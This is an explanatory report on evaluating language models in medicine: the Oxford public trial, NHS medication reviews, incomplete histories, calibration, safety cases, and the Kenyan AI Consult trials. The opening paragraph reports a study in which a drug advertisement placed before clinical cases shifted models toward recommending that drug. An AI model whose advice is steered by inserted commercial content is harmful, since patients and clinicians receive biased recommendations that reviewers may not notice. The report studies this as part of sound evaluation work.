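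The calculation also no longer applies if somebody changes the system after testing it. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave 12 models the same clinical cases with and without a labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the drug from 35% to 48%, and in four cases from none to all. It did not make the models recommend drugs that lacked evidence, so a reviewer who saw only the answer might notice nothing wrong. A hospital that added a paragraph about preferred suppliers to its prompt could shift the model's advice in the same way.

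The provider may change the model too. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) compared a psychiatry model called MIND with ChatGPT and OpenEvidence, using answers from mid-2025. By the time the comparison appeared, ChatGPT and OpenEvidence had both received updates. Changes in how people work with the model matter just as much. For example, the Home Office's asylum pilot is a poor guide to the same tool in regular use, when specialists check very few of the summaries.

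### When members of the public use the model

Researchers rarely test language models on real patients. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran et al., 2026) cites a review of 519 medical evaluations, only 5% of which used data from patient care. A later review of 4,609 studies found 19 prospective randomised trials with real-world data. Most published scores come from written cases in which a doctor has already gathered the important facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) also criticises such tests for starting after the history has been taken.

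*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a University of Oxford trial with 1,298 participants in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student gets a sudden severe headache at the cinema. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

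When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as these people at choosing what to do and better at naming conditions.

Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of the conversations, well below their score on the full scenarios, partly because people left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. People then often failed to pick out the right suggestion, since only about a third of the conditions the models mentioned were correct. Small differences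 in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The usual tests would not have predicted this. On exam questions about the same conditions, a model could score over 80% while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their results in each scenario were unrelated to real people's. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did, so repeating the simulation added little information.

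The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache may describe it more or less carefully than they did. The trial recruited members of the public rather than doctors, so it is weak evidence about how doctors would do with the same models. It is most relevant to the tablet in Ms Alder's waiting room, where a patient decides what to type.

The data come from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. There seems to be no published repeat of the trial with newer ones, but *SymptomAI* (2026) addresses part of the problem. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom checker. Sivanathan and colleagues report that versions that interviewed people systematically before suggesting a diagnosis did better than those that let the user lead. They also report that the interviewing versions' lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate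 than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. This suggests that better questions can recover much of what people leave out. It doesn't show that people then choose the right course of action, which the Oxford participants also had trouble doing.

### Finding a problem and knowing what to do about it

A high score may also reflect an easy question. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025, on real patient records from north-west England. The model had to find prescribing problems and propose remedies, and an experienced clinician marked its answers for 277 patients.

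| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Had a problem, and the model flagged them | 206 of 206 |
| The model also identified all their problems correctly | 121 of 206 |
| The model also proposed the right remedy | 71 of 206 |
| Had no problem, and the model left them alone | 59 of 71 |
| Everything right | 130 of 277 (46.9%) |

The bottom row would be more relevant than the first to a practice that hoped to act on the model's recommendations. Someone who read only the first row might conclude that the model was ready to use.

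Only 25 of the 178 failures were factual errors. More often, the model misinterpreted the patient's situation despite getting the pharmacology right. One patient took two strengths of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, because no single tablet contains the 3.75 mg she needed. The model treated this as an accidental duplicate and recommended stopping one of them. Another patient, a frail 80-year-old woman, had come off four heart medicines nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them. A clinician judged that about 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if the advice had been followed, though one could have caused severe harm.

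Even the perfect score in the first row is doubtful. The clinician saw the model's answers before judging each patient, and so may have overlooked problems that the model had missed and counted those results as clean. By the rule of three, 206 clean results would put the rate of missed patients below 1.5%. But when Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient, it flagged a previously flagged patient again only 96.4% of the time. At that rate, a second run would miss about 7 of the 206, or 3.6%.

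Some of the difficulty came from the set-up. The records contained codes but no doctors' notes, the prompt encouraged decisive action, and the model could not look anything up or ask a question. The secure computers that held the records could not run the largest models. A stronger model with access to the notes might do considerably better, although extra medical training did not help MedGemma, a smaller model, catch up with gpt-oss-120b.

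### When the history is incomplete

Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, tested what happens when a model receives less clinical information. They generated 1,000 conversations between a doctor and a patient with a headache or facial pain, covering 33 diagnoses in equal numbers. A complete conversation contained 40 clinical features. In others, the doctor asked about only 80, 60, 40 or 20% of them, so the shortest contained eight.

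With complete histories, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in its list 97.5% of the time. Its recommendations for patients with emergencies, such as meningitis or a bleed around the brain, matter more. It recommended routine follow-up or self-care for 7.0% of these patients when it had complete histories, and for 42.9% when it had a fifth of the information. For GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, the rate rose from 9.3% to 54.8%.

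A cautious doctor who knows little about a patient will consider more diagnoses and order more tests. GPT-5.2 listed about five possible diagnoses however much information it was given. When Auger and Scott asked models whether a patient needed a scan or a lumbar puncture (a sample of the fluid around the spine), one available answer was that it was inappropriate to decide. GPT-5.2 gave this answer 5.2% of the time with complete histories and only 13.8% of the time when four-fifths of the information was missing.

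These results are a limited forecast of performance in a clinic. The question about urgency offered four answers and no way to ask for more information, which a model in a real clinic could do. No doctors took the same test, so it is unclear how many would also have sent home a patient whose emergency looked like a migraine. The patients were also simulated, and the Oxford trial gives good reason not to treat results from simulated patients as estimates of real failure rates. But the comparison between full and partial histories holds everything else constant. It shows that incomplete histories, such as Ms Alder's summary without the warfarin, pose a danger that a score of 97.5% does not reveal.

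OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.2 with several newer models since Auger and Scott's tests in early 2026. Repeating the tests would take little work because the simulation runs automatically, but no repeat seems to have appeared yet.

### Testing for consistency

The best evidence from tests on current models concerns consistency. The satellite questions in *EarthRecord* are unrelated to medicine, but they show how much a score can depend on how testers count repeated attempts. Claude Opus 5.5's score falls from 89% on single attempts to 85% when a question counts as correct only if all three attempts are right. For the six leading models, the drop was 6.8 points on mapping questions and 2.4 points on questions that required a calculation from recorded data.

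A clinic normally runs the model once per patient, so the single-attempt score is still the right one for estimating how many patients will get bad advice. Consistency also matters, because two patients with the same symptoms should not get different advice by luck, and a model that passes a case once may fail it the next time. Some models are much less consistent than others. Over three attempts at each of the 226 satellite questions, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a mix of right and wrong answers on 13 questions. GPT-6 Luna did so on 100, and was right all three times on only 42.

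A model can be consistent and still be wrong. Sun and colleagues measured how often models in a triage task made their most common decision at a similar level of perceived risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 100% of the time, GPT-5.2 91% and Grok 4 66%. A model that always sent borderline patients home would also have scored 100%, even when that was the wrong decision.

Combining several answers can hide the same problem. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models, released up to 2025, ten times on each of 45 cases. The best model was right 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. Taking the least urgent of the ten answers improved accuracy by four percentage points, presumably because the models tended to be too cautious. But under that rule, Ms Alder would go home if just one of the ten answers was to go home. A clinic worried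 about missed bleeds might prefer to take the most urgent answer, even though this would probably lower the accuracy score.

### Calibration and the option to decline

A clinic can tolerate more errors if it knows which answers to doubt. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Among answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 90% confidence, 90% are correct. To measure the mismatch, a tester can sort answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate

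Σ (share of answers in the group) × |share correct − stated confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and gets 85 right, and gives another 100 with 70% confidence and gets 70 right. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0, or 5 percentage points. That average looks small, but all of it comes from the more confident answers, which doctors are least likely to check.

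A well-calibrated model can also be useless for deciding what to check. If it is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every patient, its calibration is perfect, but those scores don't help the doctor decide which patients need a second look.

When a system's confidence is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, it can abstain, which means passing uncertain cases to a person. The right threshold depends on the harm. If a wrong answer causes harm H and referring a case to a doctor causes harm R, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by H, is less than R, so its confidence must exceed 1 − R/H. If a wrong answer is 50 times as harmful as a referral, the threshold is 98%. An overconfident model will answer many cases that it should have referred.

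A system can also abstain by topic. MIND, the psychiatry model, generally leaves questions about drug interactions to a clinician. This rule is sensible, but it works only if the system detects that a question involves a drug, which it might not do when the complaint is a headache, as Ms Alder's was.

Abstention makes scores hard to compare. Suppose a hospital tests two invented models on the same 1,000 patients:

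| | Patients answered | Right | Published score | Right if it had answered everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000 | 920 | 92% | 920 |
| Model B | 600 | 576 | 96% | 856 |

Model B is the weaker model despite its higher score. Whether it is still the better choice may depend on whether doctors have time to see the other 400 patients properly. A hospital needs to know what share of cases the model answered, how accurate it was on those cases, and what happened to the remaining patients.

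Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work for the company Atman Labs, report that an autonomous telemedicine system's leading diagnosis agreed with the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters that passed a confidence filter and 87.0% of those that did not. The filter was useful because it removed 82% of the diagnoses that later proved unrelated to the true one. But the study had already excluded patients with several unrelated problems or no fairly definite diagnosis, which is harder to defend because a clinic can pass an uncertain case to a doctor but cannot stop complicated patients from coming in.

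The AMIE study made similar exclusions. Its patients spoke English, had one main complaint and used a computer, and staff had already established that they did not need emergency care. This was a responsible choice for a first trial with real patients, but it means that the 3% upper bound does not cover emergencies. Test teams can exclude outputs as well as patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of emergency triage with GPT-5.2, screened the outputs for gross inconsistencies and malfunctions before people rated them. Any fault removed at that stage would be missing from the ratings, although patients could still encounter it.

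### Building a safety case

Industries such as nuclear power and railways deal with these problems by requiring a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It begins with a claim specific enough to be proven false. "The summariser is safe" is too vague. Ms Alder's clinic might claim that, for adults on a blood thinner who come in with a head injury, fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries will reach a doctor without mentioning the drug.

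The argument is the reasoning for why the claim should hold. Suppose the summariser omits the drug for 1 patient in 100, and a separate program, which compares each summary with pharmacy records, misses 1 omission in 20. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 2,000, which is well within the claim. But this assumes that the two programs fail for unrelated reasons, which Butler and Finelli would not accept for aircraft software. Someone who gets her warfarin abroad may have neither a readable letter in her file nor a local pharmacy record, so both programs could fail on her case. If the second program misses half of the omissions, the rate is 1 in 200 and the claim is false. Testing the two programs together is safer. By the rule of three, this takes 3,000 cases with no undetected omission, all of them patients on blood thinners.

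Sivanathan and colleagues set three requirements for evidence about triage without a doctor, and most of what they ask would also apply to a summariser. Testers should deliberately withhold information. They should count missed emergencies and needless referrals separately and weight each by its harm, because a system that sends everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies. Before relying on simulated patients, they should also show that results with them predict results with real patients, a requirement the Oxford simulations failed.

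The clinic could start by testing the summariser on old files in which staff have already confirmed the medicines. It could then run the summariser on current patients' files for a few months, without showing doctors the summaries, and have staff check them against the files. After that, it would need to watch doctors use the summaries under ordinary time pressure. It would need a trial like the one in Kenya to find out whether patients then do better.

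Some claims are harder to test. The Alan Turing Institute gives the example of a psychiatry tool that picks out topics for follow-up from a patient's words, intonation and pace. Psychiatrists rate how relevant its suggestions are, which provides evidence about false alarms, but they cannot rate topics the tool missed, and there is no equivalent of a pharmacy record to check for them. To find missed topics, a hospital would have to record some assessments, ask other psychiatrists to mark the important topics without seeing the tool's suggestions, and accept that they will sometimes disagree.

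A safety case also states the limits within which the system may be used. The clinic's safety case might cover only adults whose records are in English, and require the system to warn the doctor about any scanned letter it cannot read. If the clinic starts seeing children, or the warning stops working, the safety case no longer applies, and somebody needs the authority to switch the summariser off.

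Monitoring checks whether the claim stays true, but a small monthly sample can miss a slight decline. Suppose staff compare 200 randomly chosen summaries a month with the original files. If the omission rate rises to 1%, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one omission that month. If it rises only from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500, the chance is about 33%, so staff could easily take several months to notice.

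Any change to the model, prompt, documents, screen or checking procedure requires new tests. Automated tests such as Auger and Scott's make this practical, but if developers keep adjusting the system until it passes the same 3,000 files, those files gradually stop being a fair sample, so the clinic needs to keep some in reserve. It also needs a contract that lets it stay on the version it tested. That version may soon be much weaker than the newest one, and the clinic would then have to choose between the model whose failures it has measured and a probably better one that it hasn't tested.

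## Whether advice from language models improves real decisions

Tests before deployment can show how often a model gives bad advice, but not whether patients do better when clinicians receive that advice. The fullest evidence comes from AI Consult, the Kenyan warning tool mentioned earlier, which checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a private social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most of the patients, often without a senior colleague to consult. Without the model, they may therefore have no second opinion.

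### How the alerts work

In 2019 and 2020, before it used a language model, Penda added hand-written decision trees to its software to check care for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that within a year its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose to over 90%, from a national baseline of 40%. Other quality programmes were running at the same time, so the decision trees may not account for all of the increase. They also covered only a narrow range of problems. In February 2024 Penda added a button that sent a clinician's notes to a language model for comment. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

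The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs automatically, without the clinician pressing a button. Whenever a clinician fills in a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt includes a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can click or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still keep her plan unchanged.

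Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

The model could suggest this only because the heart rate was in the record. Penda made missing vital signs trigger a red alert, but it relaxed the alerts about incomplete histories because they interrupted clinicians too often. The tool is therefore probably weaker when nobody has asked the patient the right question.

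### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. From March, when the main study period began, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

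The tool prevented about one treatment error per 14 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that unusually high baseline error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. When two of the panel's doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

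The results also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. During the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then had colleagues coach the clinicians, and showed each one how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. Among clinicians without it, for whom the software recorded alerts but did not display them, the share stayed at about 40%. A clinic that installed the software without the coaching might see much less benefit.

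Patients did not report a clear difference. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. What patients do after a visit may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines).

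OpenAI, which supplies the model, paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. The authors included employees of OpenAI and Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these interests could bias the comparison, but the authors still chose what to count as an error.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later, more independent trial of the same tool, funded by the Gates Foundation. Two of the paper's authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help, but OpenAI had no role in the trial itself.

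The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer could not realistically switch between the two ways of working from one patient to the next. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, of whom they analysed 9,347.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Members of a panel of six Kenyan family doctors then judged each reported event without knowing which group the officer was in.

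| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Admitted to hospital or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an odds ratio for treatment failure of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect. In absolute terms, their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

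### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

The table seems to show slightly more failures with the tool, with an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08, but the adjusted ratio suggests fewer. Readers could therefore get opposite impressions of the same trial. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, while University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%.

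The likely cause is that the two groups attended different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics than at others, the raw totals partly compare clinics. Invented figures for two clinics show how far this can go:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
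|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is a third higher with it because most patients in the tool group went to clinic A, where more treatments fail with or without the tool. In the real trial, a few officers with many patients and unusual results could also have shifted the raw totals.

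The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it mainly compares patients within the same clinic, but it is still uncertain. When the researchers also adjusted for patient characteristics such as age and diagnosis, the ratio changed to 0.72, and its interval, from 0.50 to 1.03, still included 1. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

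### Better notes, but not clearly better care

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits on a five-point scale. With the tool, the odds of a higher rating were about 74% greater for the diagnosis and 71% greater for the treatment plan. This doesn't mean that 74% more diagnoses were right.

The trial found no such improvement in several decisions that the researchers could count. Officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs, or at diagnosing malnutrition. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% without the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of these comparisons were small. For example, the one on antibiotics included only the 315 patients whose fever was high enough.

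Reviewers may give higher marks partly because the notes are fuller. If an officer asks about a symptom but doesn't write down the answer, a reviewer may think she never asked. An alert may prompt her to record the answer. By the end of the 2025 study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, and compared the judgements of people who had met them with those of people who had only read their notes. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving a language model's comments. A doctor then examined the same patient independently and treated them without using the model's advice. The doctor later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

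The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and said in 95% of cases that the model had helped them provide better care. But the doctors who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones.

University doctors then reviewed the records of 59 patients whose plans had seemed especially harmful or had changed a lot:

| Plans with an error (same 59 patients) | Before the model's comments | After |
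|---|---|---|
| University doctors, who read the notes | 63% | 48% |
| Clinic doctors, who had examined the patients | 93% | 90% |

The clinic doctors had met the patients, but they were not necessarily right. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the university doctors saw more value in the extra care the model recommended. The university doctors may have known more about the long-term risks, or the clinic doctors may have known better which patients would benefit from more aggressive treatment.

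Laboratory tests provided a check independent of either group's opinion. After the model's comments, the health workers planned fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they would have detected no more cases. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

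The panel in Kenya also worked from records, so its ratings may partly reflect fuller notes and overstate how much care improved. Fuller notes help the next clinician, but they matter less than a correct diagnosis.

### What clinicians did with the advice

The Kenyan panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of their responses unjustified.

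Clinicians fully followed only 195 of the 1,000 alerts, so in at least 521 of the 716 unjustified responses they followed the advice only partly or not at all. Most of the advice was good, so the main problem was probably that clinicians left good advice unused, which limits how much the tool could have helped patients. This doesn't mean Penda should press clinicians to obey every red alert, because they would then also act on more of the 4.2%.

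Some clinicians may also have had reasons that were missing from the record or that the model did not account for. One clinician in the 2025 study complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything.

An earlier study found a more worrying pattern. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024, when Penda was still using the version with a button. The reviewers judged the model's advice harmful in 115 consultations (7.8%), most often because it recommended an inappropriate medicine. They rated 37 of these as major safety concerns. The harmful advice appeared fully or partly in the clinician's final notes in 67 of the 115 cases, or 58% (Sivanathan and colleagues give 59%). A follow-up found no patients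 harmed as a result.

The tool also reduced risks. Reviewers had safety concerns about the clinician's original notes in 547 consultations, and in 118 of these (22%) the model's advice led to a change that fully or partly removed the risk. Comparing 58% with 22% suggests that clinicians were much more willing to take bad advice than good advice.

That comparison is probably unfair to the clinicians. When the researchers reexamined the major cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "adopt" such advice by changing nothing, but she had to change her plan to reduce a risk. The severity ratings were also uneven, since one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major cases. Endorsing a mistake is still a failure in a tool meant to catch mistakes, and it may make the clinician more confident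 in a bad plan.

If partial changes count as full ones, the tool reduced 118 risks and clinicians adopted 67 pieces of harmful advice. The tool would then have done more harm than good only if the average piece of harmful advice was more than about 1.8 times as dangerous as the average risk it reduced. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the risks clinicians would have noticed by themselves.

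*From model failure to system harm* draws on this study and the trial to argue that hospitals should separately record whether the advice was harmful, whether the clinician acted on it, and what happened to the patient. At Penda, harmful advice was fairly common in 2024 and clinicians often left it in their notes, but no patient was found to have suffered.

### Much better results in simulated cases

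Language models have done far better in studies where they work alone on written cases. In October 2026 Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system that starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. A language model plays several specialists who debate the options. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time, against 36.1% for generalist doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, it was right 80.3% of the time, against 46.8% for the doctors.

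The doctors worked individually with reference materials. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or teams would usually handle the harder cases, and that none took part. Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy came from the underlying model. GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the harder cases with only a short prompt, and MAI-DxO's debate added about four percentage points while lowering the estimated cost of tests.

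The emergency cases came from hospital records, and Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) describes two weaknesses in them. When a record did not contain the answer to a question, the software could generate one. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the cases corrected the official diagnosis in 13, so some of the remaining diagnoses may be wrong too. The study measured whether the diagnosis was right, but did not assess treatment safety or track patient outcomes.

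Other tests on written cases also suggest that models can outperform clinicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model matched and often beat doctors, including on real emergency cases. Sivanathan and colleagues note that clinicians had already organised the information in those cases. In Rwanda, models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on a five-point scale, according to *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*.

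This is consistent with the Kenyan trial. MAI-DxO made the diagnosis itself, while AI Consult could help only when a clinician acted on an alert. The journal's cases were also unusually hard, whereas many patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. Without the tool, about 98% of patients in the trial avoided treatment failure, so even a perfect adviser could have prevented only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients.

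The trial also used GPT-4o, which Penda chose partly because it answered quickly. OpenAI has since replaced it with far more capable models. AI Consult can run on a different model, so Penda could test whether a newer one does better. The trial gives little indication of how much a newer model would help, since clinicians would still have to act on its advice.

Other randomised trials have tested different uses. In their trial report, Agweyu and colleagues cite two published in 2026, one of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary to specialist care and one of a primary care chatbot designed with the local community. They also cite a Japanese pilot trial in which clinicians wrote better notes when a model helped, though this is again evidence about notes rather than decisions. The Oxford trial with members of the public is closer to a test of decisions, and in it, access to a model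 did not help people choose the right course of action.

### How large a trial would have to be

The researchers in Kenya designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That was a lot to expect from a tool that only comments on notes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂, a simple trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

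The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 80% chance of detection. The researchers then allowed for two complications. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, which raised the number needed by half, and they expected to lose touch with 10% of patients. With the same allowances, the formula gives these totals for both groups together:

| Treatment failure without the tool | With the tool | Patients needed |
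|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | about 7,700 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | about 36,000 |
| 2.0% | 1.8% | about 244,000 |

The trial's target of 9,000 was slightly more conservative than the figure in the first row. The second row matches the trial's best estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000. If that estimate is right, the trial had only about a quarter of the patients it needed.

Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in these events would take more than 100,000 patients, and co-author Bilal Mateen told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 to detect a meaningful one. At this trial's enrollment rate, enrolling that many would take more than three years, and by then the model would be badly out of date.

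A trial would cost less if it studied patients who are more likely to do badly. If 10% of a group would normally have a treatment failure, a trial could detect a fall to 7.5% with about 6,700 patients, fewer than the Kenyan trial enrolled. This is the same relative improvement as a fall from 2% to 1.5%. Such a trial would provide less evidence about coughs and colds, but more about the patients for whom a second opinion matters most.

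A longer follow-up would also help. If Njeri had sent the baby with the heart defect home, his cold might have cleared up within 14 days, and the trial could have counted his treatment as a success.

### What better decisions justify without better outcomes

Better decisions are sometimes enough to make a tool worthwhile, because doctors already know that certain treatments work. During the first weeks of the 2025 study, AI Consult produced several red alerts for an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The infant died, and the clinician may never have seen the alerts because the software did not yet display them reliably. Clinicians don't need a new trial to know that such a child should get oxygen, so a tool that reliably prompted them to give it would be worth having. Penda could count how often its alerts lead to treatments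 already known to work.

A higher rating for a treatment plan is weaker evidence, because it depends on the reviewer's view of what will help. Alex London's example of radical mastectomy shows that a whole profession can be wrong about what helps. The Kano results are another reason for caution, because the reviewers there disagreed about whether the plans had improved at all.

The trial's evidence on safety is also limited. No serious event in the tool group was judged to be related to the tool, but with 4,693 patients in that group, the true rate of such events could be as high as about 1 in 1,600 by the rule of three. At that rate, Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year would lead to about 250 serious events related to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the similar results in the two groups as proof of equal safety.

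It seems reasonable for Penda to keep using AI Consult while continuing to look for harm, because clinicians still examine every patient and make every decision, and the costs are low enough that even a very small benefit would be worthwhile. The model costs about four cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, though neither figure includes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

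The same results would not justify telling patients that the tool makes them healthier, or replacing clinical officers with a model. Penda's hand-written rules coincided with a much larger rise in adherence to guidelines than any researchers have measured since, but neither the 2025 study nor the trial tested the language model against an expanded set of those rules, a comparison that supporters of interpretable models would want.

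## Whether human reviewers catch the model's errors

The value of human review depends on how many of the model's mistakes reviewers catch and how much of its good advice they overrule.

### What a reviewer adds and takes away

The doctor in the earlier calculation overruled only 2% of right advice. Suppose a reviewer overrules 3%, and again catches 60% of the wrong advice from a model that is wrong in 5% of cases. In 10,000 cases, she corrects 300 of the model's 500 errors but introduces 285 new ones by overruling some of its 9,500 right answers. That leaves 485 errors, or 4.85%, which is only 15 fewer than the model made alone.

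Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change | Model alone | Model with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4.85% |
| She catches 80% of wrong advice | 5% | 3.85% |
| She catches 40% of wrong advice | 5% | 5.85% |
| She overrules 1% of right advice | 5% | 2.95% |
| She overrules 5% of right advice | 5% | 6.75% |
| The model is wrong in 10% of cases | 10% | 6.70% |
| The model is wrong in 1% of cases | 1% | 3.37% |

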